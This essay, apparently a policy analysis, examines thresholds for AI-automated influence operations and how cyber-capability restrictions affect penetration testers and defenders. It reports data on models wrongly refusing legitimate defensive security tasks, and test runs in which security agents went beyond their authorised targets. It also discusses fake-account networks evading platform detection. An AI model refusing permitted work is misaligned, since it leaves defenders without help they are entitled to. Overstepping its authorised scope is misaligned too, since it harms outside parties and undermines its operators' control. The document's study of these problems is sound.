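The experiments also suggest that much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from the volume of its output. Hackenburg and colleagues limited one AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, to match how the debaters wrote. It then did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

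Most social media posts are short, so the restricted AI is probably the better guide to how persuasively a network of fake accounts would argue. Each account might argue about as well as a coached debating champion. The danger would come more from the unlimited supply of such accounts than from superhuman eloquence.

### Simulated networks and a real campaign

Simulations offer some evidence about whether models can coordinate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando and colleagues had language-model agents play both the influence operators and the ordinary users of a social network. Operators who only knew which other agents were on their side coordinated almost as closely as operators who discussed strategy and voted on it. A human organiser may therefore not need to plan each account's behaviour. But because models also played the ordinary users, the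 simulation is poor evidence about how real people would react.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used Claude to run about 100 invented personas on X and Facebook for several political clients. Claude helped with the content and decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real person's post, decisions an employee would make in an ordinary operation. Humans still supplied the political aims, so on the scale of human involvement the campaign was somewhere between a model that performs most steps and one that receives only a goal.

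The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. This doesn't prove that the campaign failed, because the operators seem to have preferred a long, quiet presence to sudden popularity. Anthropic had no measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

Many of the campaigns that developers have detected reached few people. In May 2024, OpenAI rated five covert operations that had used its models. None scored above two on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, although AI had helped the operators write more.

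If an influence operation already writes more than anyone reads, a model that writes ten times as much won't get it more readers. A threshold that counted only posts or accounts could therefore classify a model as dangerous for producing posts that nobody reads. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive the message is.

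The low reach of detected campaigns may understate how well undetected ones do, because investigators are more likely to find clumsy operations and the most successful ones may look like ordinary political enthusiasm. The figures also come from periods when people did much of the work. They are a reason to include audience size in a threshold, but audiences may not stay small.

### Whether automation escapes the objections to persuasion

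A threshold for automated influence would answer the complaint about testing fairly well. Testers could build a private copy of a social network, give the model an aim and record what it does, much as they do on a cyber range. The record would include how many accounts the model created, how long each one lasted and how often a human helped. Testers would not need to decide what counts as a country-wide change agent.

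A threshold for running a whole operation would also partly answer the objection that persuasion has good uses as well as harmful ones. Charities, health services and political parties all have good reasons to want a persuasive model, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. Far fewer people have a good reason to run 1,000 false identities and hide them from a platform. The threshold wouldn't completely separate good uses from harmful ones, because answering a company's customers through one honest account takes many of the same skills.

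Even a fully automated influence operation might not meet OpenAI's severity threshold, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A foreign government could swing an election without traceably causing any of these. Lowering the dollar threshold for economic damage wouldn't help much, since the main harm is that people lose a fair vote.

Other scenarios would cause more financial damage, faster. For example, 10,000 automated accounts could spread a false story that a large bank is about to fail, each adapting it to a different town, and depositors could withdraw their money within hours. The bank's customers and regulators might have no time to correct the story. This would come closer to meeting OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate, but the damage would have to spread well beyond one bank to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. No developer appears to have shown that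 a model can carry out such an operation.

So an automation threshold would probably still not meet OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category. It could reasonably be a research category, which doesn't have to meet those criteria. OpenAI's existing category of long-range autonomy doesn't cover influence operations or fraud.

### The categories that exist now

Google DeepMind, the European Union and OpenAI each have a category for harmful manipulation. None of them mentions autonomous operation in defining it.

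| | Google DeepMind | EU code of practice | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers | Strategic distortion of behaviour, including influence operations and election interference |
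| Threshold | One exploratory level | Companies define their own | None described |
| Main check | Tests before release | Model evaluations, normally with outside evaluators | Monitoring after release |
| Autonomous operation | Not mentioned | Only as a general source of risk | Not mentioned |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the only written threshold of the three. A model reaches the threshold if it can change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model" in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. That wording fits a chatbot better than a network of accounts. Someone who argues with a fake account is interacting with the model, but someone who only sees that 200 accounts have liked a post probably isn't.

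If a model reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to make a safety case before releasing it widely. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model because it expects that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for having no threshold at all.

Google DeepMind's tests measure persuasion. When the company introduced the category, a representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a design that records people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. Some of the models are explicitly told to steer people and others aren't. This lets the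 company measure how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it, but not whether the model could run a campaign.

The EU changed its approach during drafting. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft had made testing for disinformation voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported. The final text made harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

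The definition of manipulation in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fits covert accounts fairly well, because it refers to personalised targeting and to people who can't reasonably detect the influence. Elsewhere the code lists the ability to operate autonomously, the level of human oversight and the ease of running a model at scale as possible sources of any systemic risk, so a careful company would consider automated campaigns. But the code gives automation as an example in its definition of cyber risk and not in its definition of manipulation, so a less careful company could test only a few conversations.

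OpenAI's governance framework, its compliance document for California and the EU, is the only one of the three to name influence operations, and its approach to manipulation is also the least developed. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for its other three categories but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It describes no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its two upper cyber tiers, by contrast, both refer to end-to-end operations.

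Monitoring is useful here, since an AI developer's own monitoring exposed the network of 100 personas. But it doesn't help if the operators download a model and run it themselves, and it depends on the developer's honesty. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and a usage policy for customers doesn't address that.

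### What a workable threshold would specify

A threshold for influence operations would need to settle the scale of the campaign, how well it survives detection, its effect on an audience and how much a human directs it. This version is an illustration, and no developer has adopted it:

> Given a political aim, a budget and a novice operator, the model can keep 1,000 accounts active for 60 days against realistic platform defences and bring a large audience of real people into contact with them.

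The figure of 1,000 accounts is arbitrary, but some figure is necessary to distinguish a model that replaces one employee by running five accounts from one that replaces an organisation by running thousands. The threshold should count only accounts that behave differently from one another, because a platform can easily remove 1,000 copies of the same persona.

Detection can change the result more than the number of accounts does. If a platform removes 2 percent of the surviving accounts each day, about 300 of the original 1,000 remain after 60 days. At 5 percent a day, about 46 remain. To keep all 1,000 running, the model would have to replace 20 accounts a day in the first case and 50 in the second, each with a new phone number or whatever else the platform requires. To measure this, developers would need a social media company to lend its detection systems. That company might worry about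 teaching models to evade them.

The audience's response is the hardest part to test, because nobody can ethically run a deceptive campaign on the public to see if it works. Volunteers on a closed network know they are in a study. Simulated users are cheap, but they may be much easier or harder to interest than real people.

Testers also have to choose between measuring immediate and lasting effects. Suppose people's final ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, after adjusting for their starting ratings. A trial would need only about 40 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12.9-point effect that AI had immediately after a conversation. Detecting the 1.9 points that remained months later would require about 1,700 people in each group and months of waiting. A developer could reasonably use the short trial before release and reserve the long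 one for occasional research, but it should not then claim that the short trial measures a lasting change in public opinion.

Thresholds for influence operations need to treat human direction differently from the cyber thresholds. Nearly every influence operation starts with a person who wants a particular political result, so choosing the aim shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. Operational choices should count, such as whom to approach, when an account should post and what to do after a ban. As with a cyberattack, testers could give those choices to a novice who accepts whatever the model suggests, and see whether the campaign goes just as well.

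Because of the audience requirement, a model could run all 1,000 accounts perfectly and still fall short of this threshold. That seems right for a threshold that triggers strict safeguards before release. As soon as a model can manage the accounts, a developer could apply lighter safeguards, such as watching for customers who operate many personas at once. Some protection would then be in place if an automated campaign did find an audience.

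## Penetration testers and defenders caught by the cyber thresholds

Many of the people who want a model to break into a network have permission to do so. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The client and the tester first sign an agreement that lists the systems, dates and methods the client allows. The tester then goes through much the same stages as a criminal intruder.

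A model that can carry out a whole penetration test can also carry out most of a criminal attack. If a shipping company hires a tester to find out whether anyone could steal its customer records, the model may run the same commands for the tester as it would for a thief. The only difference is the tester's signed agreement with the company, which the model can't detect from the network. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

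A capability threshold doesn't depend on a model's purpose, so a model built for testers gets the same rating as an equally capable one built for thieves. The developer then has to separate the two groups, using safeguards for ordinary users and a trusted access programme that gives vetted security professionals abilities other users don't get.

### Authorised testing under SB 53

SB 53's list of exclusions doesn't include authorised security testing. An exclusion is usually unnecessary, because an ordinary test causes no catastrophic damage and a tester who supervises the model provides human oversight.

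The thresholds are hardest to apply when a test goes wrong, for example if a tester gives an agent its goal and goes home, and the agent destroys $1.2 billion worth of the client's data overnight. The client's permission would matter for the listed crimes, since taking property with the owner's consent isn't theft. Its effect is less clear for a cyberattack, because the law doesn't define the term. A court might well decide that an authorised test isn't an attack, but that argument would fail if the agent had entered another company's systems. A federal agency lawfully testing its own network could rely on the exclusion for federal activity, but a city government could not.

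SB 53 does not require developers to refuse penetration testers' requests. It may still encourage caution, because California can fine a large developer for failing to apply the safeguards in its published framework but has no equivalent penalty for refusing too much.

### What automation offers defenders

In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help, and the organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

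The DARPA systems worked on source code. Later that year, researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI compared AI agents with ten professional testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its reports were correct. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. At those rates, a client that can now afford one 40-hour test a year for $2,400 could afford three at $720 each.

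ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the humans and struggled with software it had to operate through a graphical interface. One network and ten people are also too few to show how agents compare with the profession as a whole. But the result is good evidence that a cheap agent can do a useful share of the work, and most 2026 models are much more capable than those in the study.

The biggest claims since then concern finding flaws in software. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that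 the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw.

These figures come from OpenAI, and the reports don't quite match. The Vanguard USA gives one account in which the 948 were "potential issues" and another in which the owners had already patched everything. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The number of exploits is therefore a poor measure of how much safer Linux has become.

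A European review offers better evidence that the findings are real, because the software's maintainers did the checking. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used several companies' models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. The 95 percent figure doesn't cover findings the maintainers did not assess or flaws the models missed.

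Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik's network routers. Researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. The work directly protected owners of vulnerable equipment, using models that can also help people exploit software.

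### What the restrictions stopped

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it warned that the extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. The safeguards might also interrupt long-running agents or tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The interruptions are more disruptive for customers who use the API, which connects other software to the model. A user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A testing firm that has built its own tool on the API could start an overnight test and find in the morning that it ended at 1 a.m.

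OpenAI also decided to offer Astra's advanced cyber use to a small group of testers first, and to widen access later through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security professionals, and it has had two tiers since August 2026. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the separate filters that screen ordinary users' cyber requests. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

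OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, gaining wider permissions on a machine or combining several exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that the results depended heavily on the tier.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
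| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Defenders who passed the checks for Blue gained almost nothing for this kind of work. Blue removes the filters around Sol, but Sol itself is trained to refuse some requests. For example, OpenAI says Sol still refuses to attack live systems, which clients often want tested. The requests in this evaluation were deliberately advanced, so Blue customers presumably fared much better with everyday tasks such as reviewing code.

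One of the requests, which only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled, was for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies in its Chrome browser. Cookies can let someone into a victim's accounts without a password, so thieves want such programs. A penetration tester might want one to show a client what a stolen laptop would reveal.

GPT-5.6-Cyber had the same High rating as Sol and wasn't better at everything. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. So a large part of what Red customers gained in August was permission rather than ability. OpenAI chose the tiers that determined who got that permission, and could have made them more generous or stricter under the same threshold.

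### Wrongful refusals

OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests included only requests that OpenAI wanted the model to refuse, so the refusal rates, 91.5 percent for Astra and 59 percent for Sol, don't measure how often the models refuse legitimate requests. A model that refused every question about security would score 100 percent and be useless to defenders.

To measure wrongful refusals, testers must send a model requests it should accept. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) did this with 2,390 interactions from a collegiate competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, and the models refused 12.2 percent of them outright. Campbell works at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models.

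| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a machine) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Even the lower refusal rates could disrupt the response to an emergency. If each request had an independent 18.9 percent chance of being refused, a defender who made ten requests during an incident would have an 88 percent chance of at least one refusal.

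Vocabulary explained much of the pattern. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often. When the researchers removed that explanation from a set of requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell suggests that models treat a claim of authorisation as a sign that the task is dangerous. That caution is reasonable, since the extortionist and the spies in Anthropic's 2025 reports both posed as security testers, but it makes honest users more likely to be refused when they say they have permission.

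Campbell's results show that defenders had this problem before OpenAI applied its highest threshold, and would probably still have some of it if OpenAI removed the threshold. The results can't show what Astra refuses, because Campbell published them in March 2026, six months before the Critical designation.

A low rate of wrongful refusals can still affect many people, because most users aren't criminals. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests that look like hacking, and 100 come from criminals. If its safeguards block 91.5 percent of the criminals' requests and 12.2 percent of the others (Campbell's figure), they stop about 92 criminal requests and 1,208 legitimate ones. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable rate for defenders using Astra. It could calculate one by running a sample of approved customers' past requests through the safeguards that ordinary users face.

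### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the networking company Cisco's security research team, Talos, argues that this friction burdens only defenders. In his main example, Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but its usual commercial model refused the forensic work. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves, and the switch delayed the response.

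Hugging Face could make the switch quickly because its business is hosting such models, but a hospital's two-person security team probably couldn't. Attackers can choose a downloadable model with few restrictions, or remove the safety training from one that has more. Bianco argues that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders are accepting restrictions without getting a much better model in return.

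His example is strong evidence that a refusal can hurt a victim during a real attack, but weaker evidence against capability thresholds, because it doesn't show that a threshold caused the refusal. Part of the industry also had access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says OpenAI was allowing large companies, including Cisco, IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, to build its cyber models into their products.

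Smaller firms have a different complaint about that arrangement. A three-person testing firm may compete with companies that already have the best models, and it has fewer people to handle identity checks, legal declarations and security requirements. If the paperwork takes 30 hours, that is a quarter of the firm's working week, but only a tiny fraction of IBM's. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers also object that Daybreak Blue leaves them behind attackers who use unrestricted models.

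OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, replied that without suitable safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective". Weaker unrestricted models don't refute this, because a criminal could still do more with Astra than with GLM-5.2, but the argument becomes less convincing as downloadable models catch up.

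OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argued against limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners, because "attackers will not wait". OpenAI proposed several levels of access, with stricter vetting for more powerful models, and planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water companies through security contractors. Five months later, it started Astra's advanced cyber use with a small group of testers, which is compatible with its earlier position if this stage is short.

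Anthropic's Glasswing programme also gives vetted users abilities that its public models might block, according to IBTimes Australia. Anthropic appears to have no separate cyber threshold, so a company can evidently offer defenders restricted access without one.

### Access since September 2026

OpenAI has widened access in stages. Two days after the Critical designation, it announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This could help a water company that can't afford a security team, but it's less clear that it would help a small commercial firm that tests security for shops and law offices.

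On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a more specialised model. Selected Red customers got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it. The Vanguard USA adds that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so Red customers now get a more capable model as well as broader permission.

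OpenAI also lists NATO, ENISA, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry among its users. The company says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, but it doesn't appear to have published how many have Red access, how many applicants it rejected or how long applicants wait. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether access has widened much for anyone outside governments and large companies.

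### Whether vetting works

There is little direct evidence that vetting keeps criminals out. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations, but to provide that evidence a developer would also need to publish how many vetted accounts it later caught misusing its models. Even a count of zero would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the vetting worked or that the monitoring missed the misuse.

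Professional credentials don't guarantee that someone won't carry out attacks. In 2025, American prosecutors charged two people with carrying out ransomware attacks. The two had worked in incident response and ransom negotiation, and both pleaded guilty. People with that background might well have passed an identity check. Such cases are rare, so they are a reason to monitor vetted users rather than refuse the whole profession.

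Vetting people also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. Over 100 independent runs at those rates, the older model would almost certainly go out of bounds at least once, while the newer one would have about a 7 percent chance of doing so. Both figures come from OpenAI itself, and real networks may lead a model out of bounds in ways the tests don't. The improvement still matters a great deal to an honest tester, who could break the law by accident if his agent attacked the wrong company.

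### Proposed remedies

Identity checks are the easiest remedy to apply widely. They make it harder for a banned criminal to return under another name, and they help investigators after an attack. OpenAI planned to require hardware security keys, small devices needed to log in, for individual Daybreak accounts from September 2026. These make it much harder for a thief to take over a vetted account. But checking a tester's passport doesn't show whether the hospital he wants to attack has hired him.

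Proof of authorisation addresses that problem. Testers already have signed agreements, and a developer could ask a tester's client to confirm the agreement by placing a code on the client's website. Campbell recommends that developers handle authorisation through the system around the model, instead of through a sentence in the request, so that honest explanations don't raise suspicion. OpenAI has moved in this direction with GPT-6 Cyber, whose safeguards check whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do.

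This remedy suits planned tests better than emergencies. A company that discovers an intruder can't wait two days for a developer to read its contract, so incident responders would need approval in advance. The remedy also works poorly for research on software that people run on their own machines, because there may be no client to sign anything.

The developer or the tester could limit the model's targets to an agreed list of machines. If software outside the model enforces the list, it constrains both a dishonest tester and a model that strays from its assigned targets. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers define which systems a model may touch, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must come from approved networks by default. But approving the network a request comes from doesn't limit its target, so a criminal could still attack a stranger's systems from an approved network.

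Limiting which targets a model can attack works much better against whole operations than against exploits. A tester can let a model attack only his own copy of a browser, then use the finished exploit on anyone. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers both abilities, but one set of restrictions is unlikely to suit both. A developer could reasonably give many testers a model that attacks only confirmed targets, while restricting the writing of new exploits for important software more tightly.

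Delaying a model's release gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. Suppose maintainers can fix 30 a week. They would need almost 20 weeks to fix the 588 unknown Linux flaws, and in a three-month delay they would fix only about 390. Users would then have to install the fixes, and attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. A delay would help most if the developer gave maintainers early access and money for repairs, and based the length of the delay on their progress. It would help least if another company released an equally capable model in the meantime.
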